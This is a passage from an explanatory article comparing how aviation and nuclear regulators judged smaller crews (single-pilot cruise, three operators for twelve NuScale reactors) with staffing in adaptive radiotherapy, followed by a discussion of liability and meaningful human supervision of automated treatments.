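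Calling a resting pilot back to help takes time, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes and the pilot also needs a briefing. Crews said it was hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. An oncologist on call for adaptive radiotherapy is usually awake, but also will not have followed the session before arriving.

Some results favoured the smaller crew. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not a rest period had just ended early. But the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the test did not show how a pilot alone would cope. One of the experiments also had few participants.

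EASA concluded that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. This does not prove that the smaller crew would be dangerous. The researchers could not judge how well some planned support systems would work because manufacturers had not supplied the details. The agency put the burden of proof on those who wanted fewer pilots, and it now wants evidence that new cockpit technology is beneficial with two pilots on board before anyone reconsiders crew size.

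### Three operators for twelve reactors

The US nuclear regulator reached the opposite conclusion for a new plant design. The company behind it, NuScale (2021), planned to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. Existing rules would have required a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor. NuScale first proposed six operators in total, then three. It also dropped the shift technical advisor, an engineering post that regulators had required since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

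NuScale tested the three-person crew in a simulator of the full control room. The scenarios were deliberately worse than the accidents the plant's design must withstand, and included damage to a reactor core and an event that affected all the reactors at once. The crews completed every task except one administrative job, which they set aside to deal with something more urgent. Average workload for each position was between 10 and 28 out of 100, and crews averaged 97% for awareness of the plant's condition.

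According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), two crews took part in three scenarios. If each crew ran each scenario once, success in all six runs would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in such events, so the simulator results alone could not justify the change.

Most of the justification came from the reactor's design. In the accidents the plant must withstand, nobody has to act for 72 hours. In the rarer accidents beyond those, only two human actions matter, and one operator can perform either from the control room. The approval depends on these conditions, and a company that builds the plant must still apply for an exemption from the ordinary staffing rules.

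| | One pilot in the cruise | Three reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | As safe as two pilots | Able to handle the hardest tasks without excessive workload |
| Main evidence | Two simulator experiments and a survey | Simulator tests with two crews, plus the safety of the design |
| If nobody acts | The autopilot flies on, but someone must eventually take over | The reactors shut down and cool themselves for days |
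| Result | Not demonstrated | Accepted, with conditions |

The committee agreed that the crew could be smaller but called this a major departure from decades of practice. It recommended adding an independent engineer during the first start-up. It also warned that operators might come to trust the computer interface too much, and therefore wanted drills that include partial, confusing interface failures as well as complete ones.

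Radiotherapy resembles both nuclear power and aviation. Staff can usually stop the beam safely, as operators can shut down a reactor, so a small team may cope well with a visible breakdown. But the machine will follow a wrong outline perfectly unless a second person questions it, just as an aircraft will fly to the wrong diversion airport. In both industries an outside regulator examined the smaller crew on its hardest tasks before anyone worked that way, whereas a hospital normally faces no such examination when it removes a doctor from adaptive sessions.

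### Who is liable when one person supervises many treatments?

If a patient is injured, the operator, the hospital and the manufacturer may share liability, and the law differs between countries. A negligence claim against an operator usually depends on whether a reasonably competent professional would have done the same in that situation. The employer normally pays for an employee's negligence, and may also be at fault for setting an unsafe rota. The operator can still face a professional regulator or, rarely, a prosecutor.

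A manufacturer's liability depends on the country. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and does not require the patient to prove negligence, but it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In the US, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that approval through the FDA's most demanding review blocks many state-law claims over a device. When such claims fail, an injured patient has more reason to sue the hospital and its staff.

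An operator can have too many treatments to supervise effectively. Suppose each treatment needs the operator's full attention for six minutes an hour. Four treatments would keep the operator busy 40% of the time, and eight would take 80%. With eight, the operator will often be occupied with another patient when a fault begins, and might miss one that must be caught within two minutes.

RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a handbook for regulatory specialists, counts a device as supervised only if the user can intervene in time. A hospital can therefore remove effective supervision just by adding patients to the operator's screen. According to the chapter, for some very fast tasks, such as robotic eye surgery, it is safer to let the device act without human intervention and review the results afterwards. This also avoids naming a supervisor who could not have intervened in time.

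Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in an article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, an operator with little real control can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. US accident investigators found that the car's only operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for inadequate oversight of its operators and for failing to address automation complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

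The objection is weaker in Vasquez's case, because she had only one car to watch and could stop it. Supervisors can also prevent harm, as the sepsis study suggests. Naming a person with the authority to stop a treatment gives patients someone to turn to, and supervisors might be less careful if they had no personal responsibility.

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that an agency should have to show that its form of human oversight works before relying on it to justify an algorithm. For a hospital, that would mean testing whether one operator can catch planted faults while supervising eight treatments. If the operator misses most of them under good conditions, it is hard to justify blaming the same person for missing a real fault, and the responsibility belongs with whoever decided that one operator should supervise eight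 treatments.
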